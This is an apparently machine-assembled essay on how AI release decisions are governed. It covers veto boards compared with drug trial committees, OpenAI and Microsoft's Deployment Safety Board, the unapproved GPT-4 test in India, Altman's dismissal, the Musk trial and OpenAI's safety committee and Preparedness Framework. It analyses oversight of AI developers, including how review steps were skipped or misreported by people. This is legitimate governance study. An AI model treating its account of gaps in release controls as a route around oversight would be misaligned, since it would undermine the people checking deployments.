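In a large drug trial, patients receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment at random, and usually neither they nor their doctors know which. A data monitoring committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and statisticians, compares the groups' outcomes while the trial is running, which the drug company normally cannot do until the end. A written charter specifies when the committee meets and what difference between the groups should lead it to consider recommending that the trial stop.

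In December 2006 the committee for a Pfizer trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended the trial, which had about 15,000 patients, and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

The committee could only advise, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to continue the trial against its advice. Regulators would eventually have learned of the deaths, the ethics committees overseeing the trial could have withdrawn their approval, and patients' families could have sued. This case supports the view that advice can be enough if the adviser has the best information and outsiders can punish the company for ignoring it.

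A committee can also see warning signs and let the trial continue. In 1999 the committee for Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx noticed more deaths and heart problems among patients taking it, but allowed the trial to finish. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of its risk to the heart.

An AI safety board could copy a clinical trial committee's fixed meetings, preset thresholds and direct access to results, but it would not have the same kind of evidence. A trial committee compares deaths in two similar groups of people, while a safety board has to estimate harms that have not happened yet, with no comparison group. The nearest equivalent would be a limited test with partners, in which the board monitored how people used the model and could end the test early.

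A drug trial normally continues unless the trial committee recommends a stop. This default is easier to accept because the patients have consented and doctors are monitoring them. The company then needs a regulator's approval before it can sell the drug. An AI developer usually needs no such approval to release a model, so if its safety board used the same default, a release could go ahead without either the board or a regulator approving it.

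### The case against a veto

A veto can slow decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months. Delay can be dangerous, for instance if a board is slow to approve a fix for a security flaw that criminals are already using. A company could exempt urgent fixes and have the board review them afterwards, although staff might then call too many changes urgent.

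Schuett also argues that a company may benefit from delaying a release. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes were embarrassing, not dangerous, and investors may not punish a company for risks that fall mainly on other people.

Adding a board can also leave nobody clearly responsible. The test team may assume the board will catch a problem, while the board assumes the testers have already checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording by name who made each decision and any objection raised beforehand. They acknowledge that too much personal exposure pushes people towards the decision that is easiest to defend. For members of a safety board, that would often be to refuse the release.

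A veto also lets a few unelected people keep a useful product from millions. If they wrongly block a model that helps doctors spot cancer, patients may die. Defenders can reply that the chief executive is unelected too, and that a board with only a veto cannot make the company build anything. This only partly answers the objection, because a chief executive answers to directors, while an independent board is supposed to be hard to remove.

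Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee several companies' boards. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, a fast appeal process and a review of the supervisor's decisions. They concede that every supervisor needs another supervisor, without end.

Competition is the hardest problem for a single company to solve. If a competitor will release an equally capable model next month, a veto costs the company a month of sales and protects the public for a month at most. That month can still be valuable if software firms use it to fix the flaws the model could exploit. A veto protects the public for longer when the company is well ahead of its rivals.

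*Who Can Say No?* proposes introducing binding powers at many developers at once, which would remove part of the competitive disadvantage of stopping a release. But a contract covers only those who sign it, and the paper warns that a developer facing a costly stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. It concludes that lasting oversight will need legislation. Competition is a weaker argument against a veto over internal deployment, because a rival's launch does not make it any safer for a company to run an unreliable agent on its own systems.

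## How did OpenAI's first release board work, and why did it fail to bind?

OpenAI's first release board was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it shared with Microsoft, its main investor and the supplier of its computing power. The board was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before anyone deployed them. Microsoft tested at least one of those models on the public without waiting for the review and faced no known penalty.

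### What the companies have disclosed

Microsoft described the DSB in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, dates the paper to 26 October 2023, about three weeks before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to.

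Together they had defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one had to go to the DSB before its first release or any "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff wrote detailed papers for the board on the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them. The evidence could include attempts to make the model misbehave and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft says the board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

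Microsoft then itself reviewed each product that used the model, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks. For its Bing chatbot, for example, Microsoft added content filters and limited the number of exchanges in a session. Because Microsoft was selling the products it reviewed, this later review was a release gate but not a second key.

Microsoft did not disclose the DSB's members, its voting rule or the level of its thresholds, and these details do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one company could block a launch the other wanted, or whether anyone from outside the two companies had a seat.

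It is also unclear whether the board had a veto or could only advise. Microsoft wrote that reaching a threshold triggered a "review", while journalists and witnesses at the Musk trial usually refer to the board's approval.

Even with a veto, the DSB would have been a weak second key if all its members came from the two companies. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and increased its stake in the company's future revenue, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. A joint board could still have been useful when the companies disagreed, for instance if OpenAI wanted to launch a model that Microsoft thought would embarrass it in front of its customers. But when both companies wanted to release a product, their representatives would have had little reason to block it.

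The reviews seem to have improved. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit until November 2023, said in a video deposition that the release board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports that she compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, since there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. Her praise is faint, but her account suggests that at least some of the early weakness came from the state of the science rather than bad faith.

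### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot code-named Sydney on Bing users in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the public test to November. The test drew little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely and journalists wrote about its disturbing conversations. Microsoft then told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Readers of that statement had little reason to suspect that a later test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023.

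The DSB had not cleared the test. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it. Tasha McCauley, another director of the nonprofit, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

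Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The details of who knew that GPT-4 was being used, and when, still depend on former insiders' accounts.

Those details affect how much blame Altman deserves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test without approval. Mowshowitz is openly critical of Altman and based his list of events on a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. But Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about the deployment at the time. Both versions could be partly right if someone at OpenAI heard about the plan and objected, but Altman found out only after the test had started. He would still have had a reason to tell his directors once he knew.

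Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams from 2021 to 2024, testified that the model in the Indian test did not pose a huge risk. But she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

The companies had set capability thresholds so that weaker models would not need a review. Reviewing low-risk models could still waste time and teach staff to see the board as an obstacle, but if the companies thought the thresholds caught too many harmless models, they could have raised them. Microsoft instead skipped the review and relied on its own judgement that the model was safe enough. Campbell's argument also explains why a harmless outcome in India does not justify skipping the review, since Microsoft could have done the same with a more dangerous model.

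Mowshowitz thinks the test itself may have done lasting harm, because text about Sydney's behaviour entered the training data of later models. This is hard to check. The wider launch in February 2023 produced far more text about Sydney than the Indian test did, so stopping the test alone would have made little difference.

That wider launch had also caused friction between the companies. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a June 2023 report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft went ahead. A warning is only advice, and the report does not establish that the launch broke the DSB's rules. But in both episodes, OpenAI could not physically prevent a launch in Bing by withholding its own engineers' cooperation, because it developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers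 and Microsoft controlled Bing. It would have needed a contract that it was willing to enforce against the company it depended on for money and computing power.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The concession hurt Musk's attempt to present himself as the defender of AI safety, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft should have waited for the DSB.

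### Which GPT-4 features had approval?

Another dispute concerns what Altman told the nonprofit's directors about the DSB's decisions. In the winter of 2022, he said the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book excerpt. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes a similar account from Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the New Yorker investigation. Farrow says Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" received approval. Hagey and Farrow agree on the main point, but their accounts may not be independent, because both may have relied on Toner or people close to her.

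If the account is right, Altman may have lied, misremembered, or mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision. The unapproved features also may not have reached the public. Toner's complaint is that a director who relied on Altman's word would have wrongly believed a review had finished.

Toner discovered the discrepancy only because she asked for the papers. Directors can't do that for every statement a chief executive makes, and they have little reason to when the statement is reassuring. The DSB could have avoided the problem by sending the nonprofit's directors a short written record of each decision and any conditions attached to it, so that they depended much less on Altman's memory.

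Altman rejects the general charge of dishonesty. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Axios reports. In a filing after his cross-examination, his lawyers accused Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. The filing responded to the whole cross-examination, not specifically to Toner's account of the GPT-4 features.

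### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the nonprofit's board in advance. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and colleagues report that she was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

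McCauley and Zilis also testified that the directors had no notice. All three women have an interest in being believed, since Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and Zilis has close ties to Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy mocked Zilis for remembering messages at trial that she had not remembered in her deposition. Still, three directors gave the same account under oath, and Toner remembered specifically how she learned the news.

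The complaint about ChatGPT does not involve the DSB. No public evidence shows that the launch required a DSB review or that OpenAI skipped one. The executives may also have thought the launch too minor to bring to the directors. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and the model behind it was closely related to ones that outside developers could already use.

The directors' surprise nevertheless shows a weakness in rules based on capability thresholds. ChatGPT affected the world largely because OpenAI put a fairly familiar kind of model in a free chat window that anyone could use. A threshold that measures only what a model can do might not cover such a launch. A rule requiring notice of every new public product would have covered it, but the directors would also have received many routine announcements.

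### Murati's account of the claimed exemption

Mira Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had exempted a new model from DSB review. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and concluded that what Kwon and Altman were telling her "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board, which makes her testimony about the supposed exemption less damaging to the DSB.

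According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mowshowitz thinks it would not have been "crazy" to skip the DSB for this model, but he objects to Altman attributing the decision to a lawyer who denied making it.

Molo gave a more serious version in court, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about governance, not evidence that the events happened. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

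If Murati and Molo were talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts an important part of his version. She says that Altman gave her false information about the review, but that the review took place. This matters for judging the DSB because, in her account, the rule was followed despite an attempt to get round it.

Murati was able to protect the review because, as chief technology officer, she could question Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and insist on a review after Altman, the chief executive, had told her it was unnecessary. A junior engineer who received the same message from Altman would probably have believed it, or at least acted on it. A stronger rule would have required any exemption to be in writing, with a reason and the name of the person granting it, and a copy sent to the DSB. Murati's check with Kwon would then have been a normal step in the process.

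Murati also said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She did not claim that he wanted to release a model he knew to be dangerous.

### November 2023: the directors use their strongest power

The DSB reviewed models, but the nonprofit's directors had the power to dismiss Altman, and they did so on 17 November 2023. Their public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

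Toner testified that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. She said the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" rather than on one event. Sutskever gave the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. According to Mowshowitz, much of the supporting material came from Murati's messages.

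Toner had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. McCauley testified that Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She believed this made it impossible for them to do their job, because the nonprofit could oversee the business only with reliable information.

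The missed DSB review in India was one of the incidents that worried the directors, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. But they dismissed Altman in November 2023 because they no longer trusted him, not to stop a particular launch. His dismissal therefore tested whether they could replace a chief executive, rather than whether they could keep a specific dangerous model off the market.

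The directors could dismiss Altman only because the board had shrunk. It once had nine members, but three of Altman's allies left and OpenAI did not replace them, as Mowshowitz points out. By November it had six, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. If he had filled the vacancies with allies, the directors might not have been able to use their strongest power.

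The directors named Murati interim chief executive but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman. Mowshowitz thinks they kept quiet largely to protect her as a source. They lost her support because of this silence. She testified that they had not followed "a process that could be trusted", and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reports.

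Staff had heard no clear reason for the dismissal either, and many stood to lose money. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy shares from employees, reportedly at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would not have gone ahead. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Microsoft worked to restore Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Press reports at the time said more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept.

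The letter is not a reliable measure of support for Altman. Even Sutskever signed it, and so did Campbell, who had doubts about the company's direction. According to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms, she told the jury she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Within five days of dismissing Altman, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Campbell said she worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

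### Why dismissal was a poor substitute for a veto

Few directors would have removed Altman over a limited test of a low-risk model in India, especially if Microsoft had started it, so the board's power to dismiss him gave it less control than it seemed to. Directors could have complained, but a complaint would have carried little weight if he did not expect them to go further. They waited until they had dozens of alleged incidents, and by then the case was difficult to explain in a short statement to staff who had seen few of them.

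Dismissal also forces people to take sides on a much bigger question than the original dispute. If the directors had held up GPT-4 Turbo for a month, employees might have grumbled. Removing Altman put the company's future and the staff's share sale in doubt, which people could reasonably oppose even if they would have accepted a delay to one product.

Dismissing the chief executive doesn't by itself stop a release. The new chief executive may want the same launch, and a product that is already public stays public. To control releases this way, the directors would have to find, before the launch date, a replacement who agreed with them and whom the staff would follow.

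The opposing view is that the board had enough power but used it badly. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could have carried on under another chief executive, and that Altman won because his opponents made mistakes. The directors could have told Murati their reasons, prepared a detailed explanation for staff, spoken to Microsoft first, and perhaps waited until the share sale was over. Murati's complaint about the process somewhat supports this view, because she was a source of the allegations and still wanted Altman back.

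Better preparation would probably have helped, but Microsoft would still have had leverage because it supplied the computers and could hire the staff. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying at the time that the company was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. The directors could legally choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not make the employees or Microsoft accept the choice. It would be risky to rely on a safety power that works only if a few part-time directors outmanoeuvre a popular chief executive and a giant investor over a weekend.

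Instead of dismissing Altman, the directors could legally have passed a resolution requiring their consent to certain releases, as he had suggested in 2015. They would then have had a narrower demand to defend and a clear breach to point to if he ignored it.

In December 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework under which executives would decide on releases and the board could reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). An internal advisory group would send its safety reports to management and the board. On paper, the directors could now overrule Altman on a single model without trying to remove him.

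### The outside review

The departing directors had asked for an independent investigation as a condition of leaving. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale and announced the firm's conclusions in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

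OpenAI has answered Toner's public criticism by citing the review's conclusion that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. That conclusion counts against the popular story that the directors acted because they had seen a frightening new model, and it fits Toner's own testimony about honesty and candour. It does not show that the release process worked. The review's summary classes the dispute as one of trust, but directors who can't trust reports about safety reviews also have a problem with safety oversight.

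Outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the individual incidents. The investigators briefed two of the new directors, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, orally and produced no written report, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

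Altman has not said publicly, in any detail, why he thinks the directors turned against him. When The Verge asked him why they had lost trust, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

### What the jury decided

Musk's lawsuit made much of this testimony public. He accused OpenAI and its leaders of deceiving him, breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves when they turned a nonprofit project towards profit, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI denied the claims and argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the case that it was not a trial on the safety risks of AI.

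The accounts of the DSB mattered mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission and whether Altman was honest. In his closing argument, Molo told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, while nobody supported Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's lawyer argued that the dispute between the two men basically did not concern his client. The jury also heard from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee.

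On 18 May 2026, the jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limits for his claims were two to three years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict rested on timing, so the jurors made no finding on whether anyone broke the DSB's rules, whether Altman misled the directors about GPT-4, or whether those directors were right to dismiss him. Although OpenAI won the case, the verdict doesn't prove that its release process was sound, and it doesn't establish that the testimony Musk's supporters might cite was true. The witnesses spoke under oath, so their accounts carry more weight than interviews would, but lawyers for the two sides chose the questions and the deposition clips.

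A victory for Musk might not have changed how OpenAI approves releases. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Those remedies would have changed who ran the company and who profited from it, but a new chief executive could still have launched a model without a second approval unless the release rules also changed.

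## What powers does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that the company's own risk rules would allow. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it confirmed in writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can stop releases. But the public documents don't establish that a launch needs the committee's approval, and OpenAI has not published the documents that might settle this.

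### From giving advice to halting releases

When OpenAI's directors created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named nine members, six of whom worked for the company: Altman and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security. The other three were outside directors, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who was also an outside director, joined them in June. The members knew a lot about the models, but Altman would have been advising the board on his own launches, alongside people who worked for him.

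In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman and the employees from the committee and made it an oversight body of outside directors. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became its chair. OpenAI announced that management would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had addressed its concerns. It was unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself.

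Under the final agreements on OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the committee itself can require safeguards, up to halting a release. The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the two attorneys general.

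OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes this as an authority the committee "has and will continue to have". If that is accurate, the committee already had more power than the September 2024 announcement suggested. The nonprofit's directors defined the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, but OpenAI has not released the text.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

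OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware have nearly identical terms on the committee. California's is a memorandum that both sides signed, while Delaware's is a "Statement of No Objection" that lists OpenAI's commitments.

The committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Without this power, management could have weakened the committee by raising the thresholds in its own safety framework. The clause mentions releases but not internal deployment. The committee also oversees "model development and deployment", so it could probably demand safeguards for a model that only employees use. Its power to stop that use is less certain.

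The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This is the commitment closest to a second key, because a right of approval suggests that the company needs the committee's permission. However, the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders don't know what that practice was. If management used to brief the committee and go ahead unless it objected, the contract may preserve that arrangement.

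Under a further clause, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of a PBC normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. The clause means a director can't lawfully support a risky launch because a delay would upset investors. But the same director could argue that humanity benefits from getting a useful model early, or from OpenAI staying ahead of a less careful rival. A court would find it hard to tell whether the director sincerely believed that argument or was using it to justify a commercial decision.

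The duty also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the PBC. Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and any additional safety information they are sent. These rights protect him from being told less than the PBC's directors, but they would not have helped in a case like ChatGPT's launch, when, by several accounts, management told none of the directors beforehand.

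Kolter has little formal protection as chair. The memorandum names him as the first chair but sets no term and does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before replacing him. It also does not bar Altman from rejoining the committee as an ordinary member, although the unpublished resolution might.

### Staff and independence

The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The right is generous as written, but it does not reserve staff or money for the SSC.

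Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the same advocacy coalition, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The coalition opposed the restructuring, and the nonprofit could have such staff without OpenAI having announced them. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors has to rely on PBC employees to check their own employer's work.

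The organisation of that safety staff is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

As of September 2026, all the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. They owe duties to both organisations, so the agreements require annual training on how to keep those duties separate. The agreements also require a second director, besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not named one as of September. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

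A second independent director would be of limited help because that person doesn't have to join the SSC. Kolter could remain the only committee member with no role on the PBC's board.

The Not For Private Gain coalition also thinks the nonprofit's finances could bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee members' duty to consider only the mission should prevent this bias, but they would still know that a slower company might leave the nonprofit with less to give away.

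Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, which is some evidence against his claim.

### Who can enforce the agreements?

If the PBC ignored the committee, the nonprofit could sue it for breaching their contract. But most of the nonprofit's directors also direct the PBC, so they might prefer to settle the matter quietly or not pursue it.

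The attorneys general don't have this conflict. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. According to Not For Private Gain, both could also use their powers over charities if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

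Enforcement would be slow, however, because an attorney general would first have to learn of the problem. The memorandum requires senior PBC managers to be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. It does not require similar meetings with the SSC, whose members would know most about a disputed launch.

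The notice rules are also weaker for changes to the committee than for some other changes. For example, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC. For a material change to the SSC's authority, it must give only "advance notice", with no minimum period, and the memorandum doesn't give California an express right to refuse. The attorney general could still argue that abolishing the power to halt releases would break the promise that the committee "will continue" to have it.

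The mission-only duty appears in the PBC's charter as well as in the agreements. Normally only shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public purpose, but OpenAI's investors have little reason to complain that it launched a profitable model too soon. The memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee or a member of the public probably could not enforce it.

OpenAI has not published the approval contract, the September 2024 resolution, or the agreement on staff and services. It must give the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract. Some security details may need to stay secret, but an attacker would gain little from learning which launches need a vote.

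### How a test result becomes a launch decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

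Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development.

The rules apply to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. This includes major AI agents that only employees use, and older models that OpenAI updates with significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), not the product team, decides unclear cases.

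GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG then decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for deeper tests, for example by outside experts.

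On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model to receive it.

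For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions, such as giving access only to trusted customers. The framework requires its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

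OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is part of the release gate but doesn't hold a second key, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. That person can reject the SAG's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the SAG, because under the Preparedness Framework the group explicitly can't "filibuster". Management also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

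Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the SSC can review decisions after management makes them and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework doesn't require management to wait for the committee before launching. It predates the restructuring, so it leaves out the committee's own power to halt a release.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating, so the rating doesn't amount to a ban. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws.

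### Did OpenAI have rules ready for a Critical model?

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI expected to add one before any model reached that level, but had not published an update when it rated Astra Critical.

Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI has a partial defence, because the rule requires it to specify safeguards but not to include them in the framework itself. It also paused work while it strengthened its controls. But without a standard written in advance, the SSC has less to judge management's decision against.

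OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by mid-November, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that models currently need a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external release. The SAG "may" review the conclusions, and the SSC oversees them. Reviewing models at each stage is better than checking them once before launch, but the word "may" suggests that some decisions never reach the SAG.

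### What happens when a rival is less careful?

OpenAI can lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. The reasoning is that a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

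If a competitor released a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon and has no filter for such requests, OpenAI could loosen its own filter but not remove every protection. If every developer followed the same rule, none could have weaker protections than the least careful one, but that developer would still influence how far the others could loosen theirs. The "overall risk" condition depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

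In deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, the SAG considers the risk that other companies' models already create, even if OpenAI has not formally lowered its requirements. The framework doesn't require the SSC's consent either to lower the requirements or to take other companies' models into account. But the committee could still insist on the original safeguards, because its power under the restructuring agreements does not depend on the thresholds.

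### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by those laws. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and the two documents apply together.

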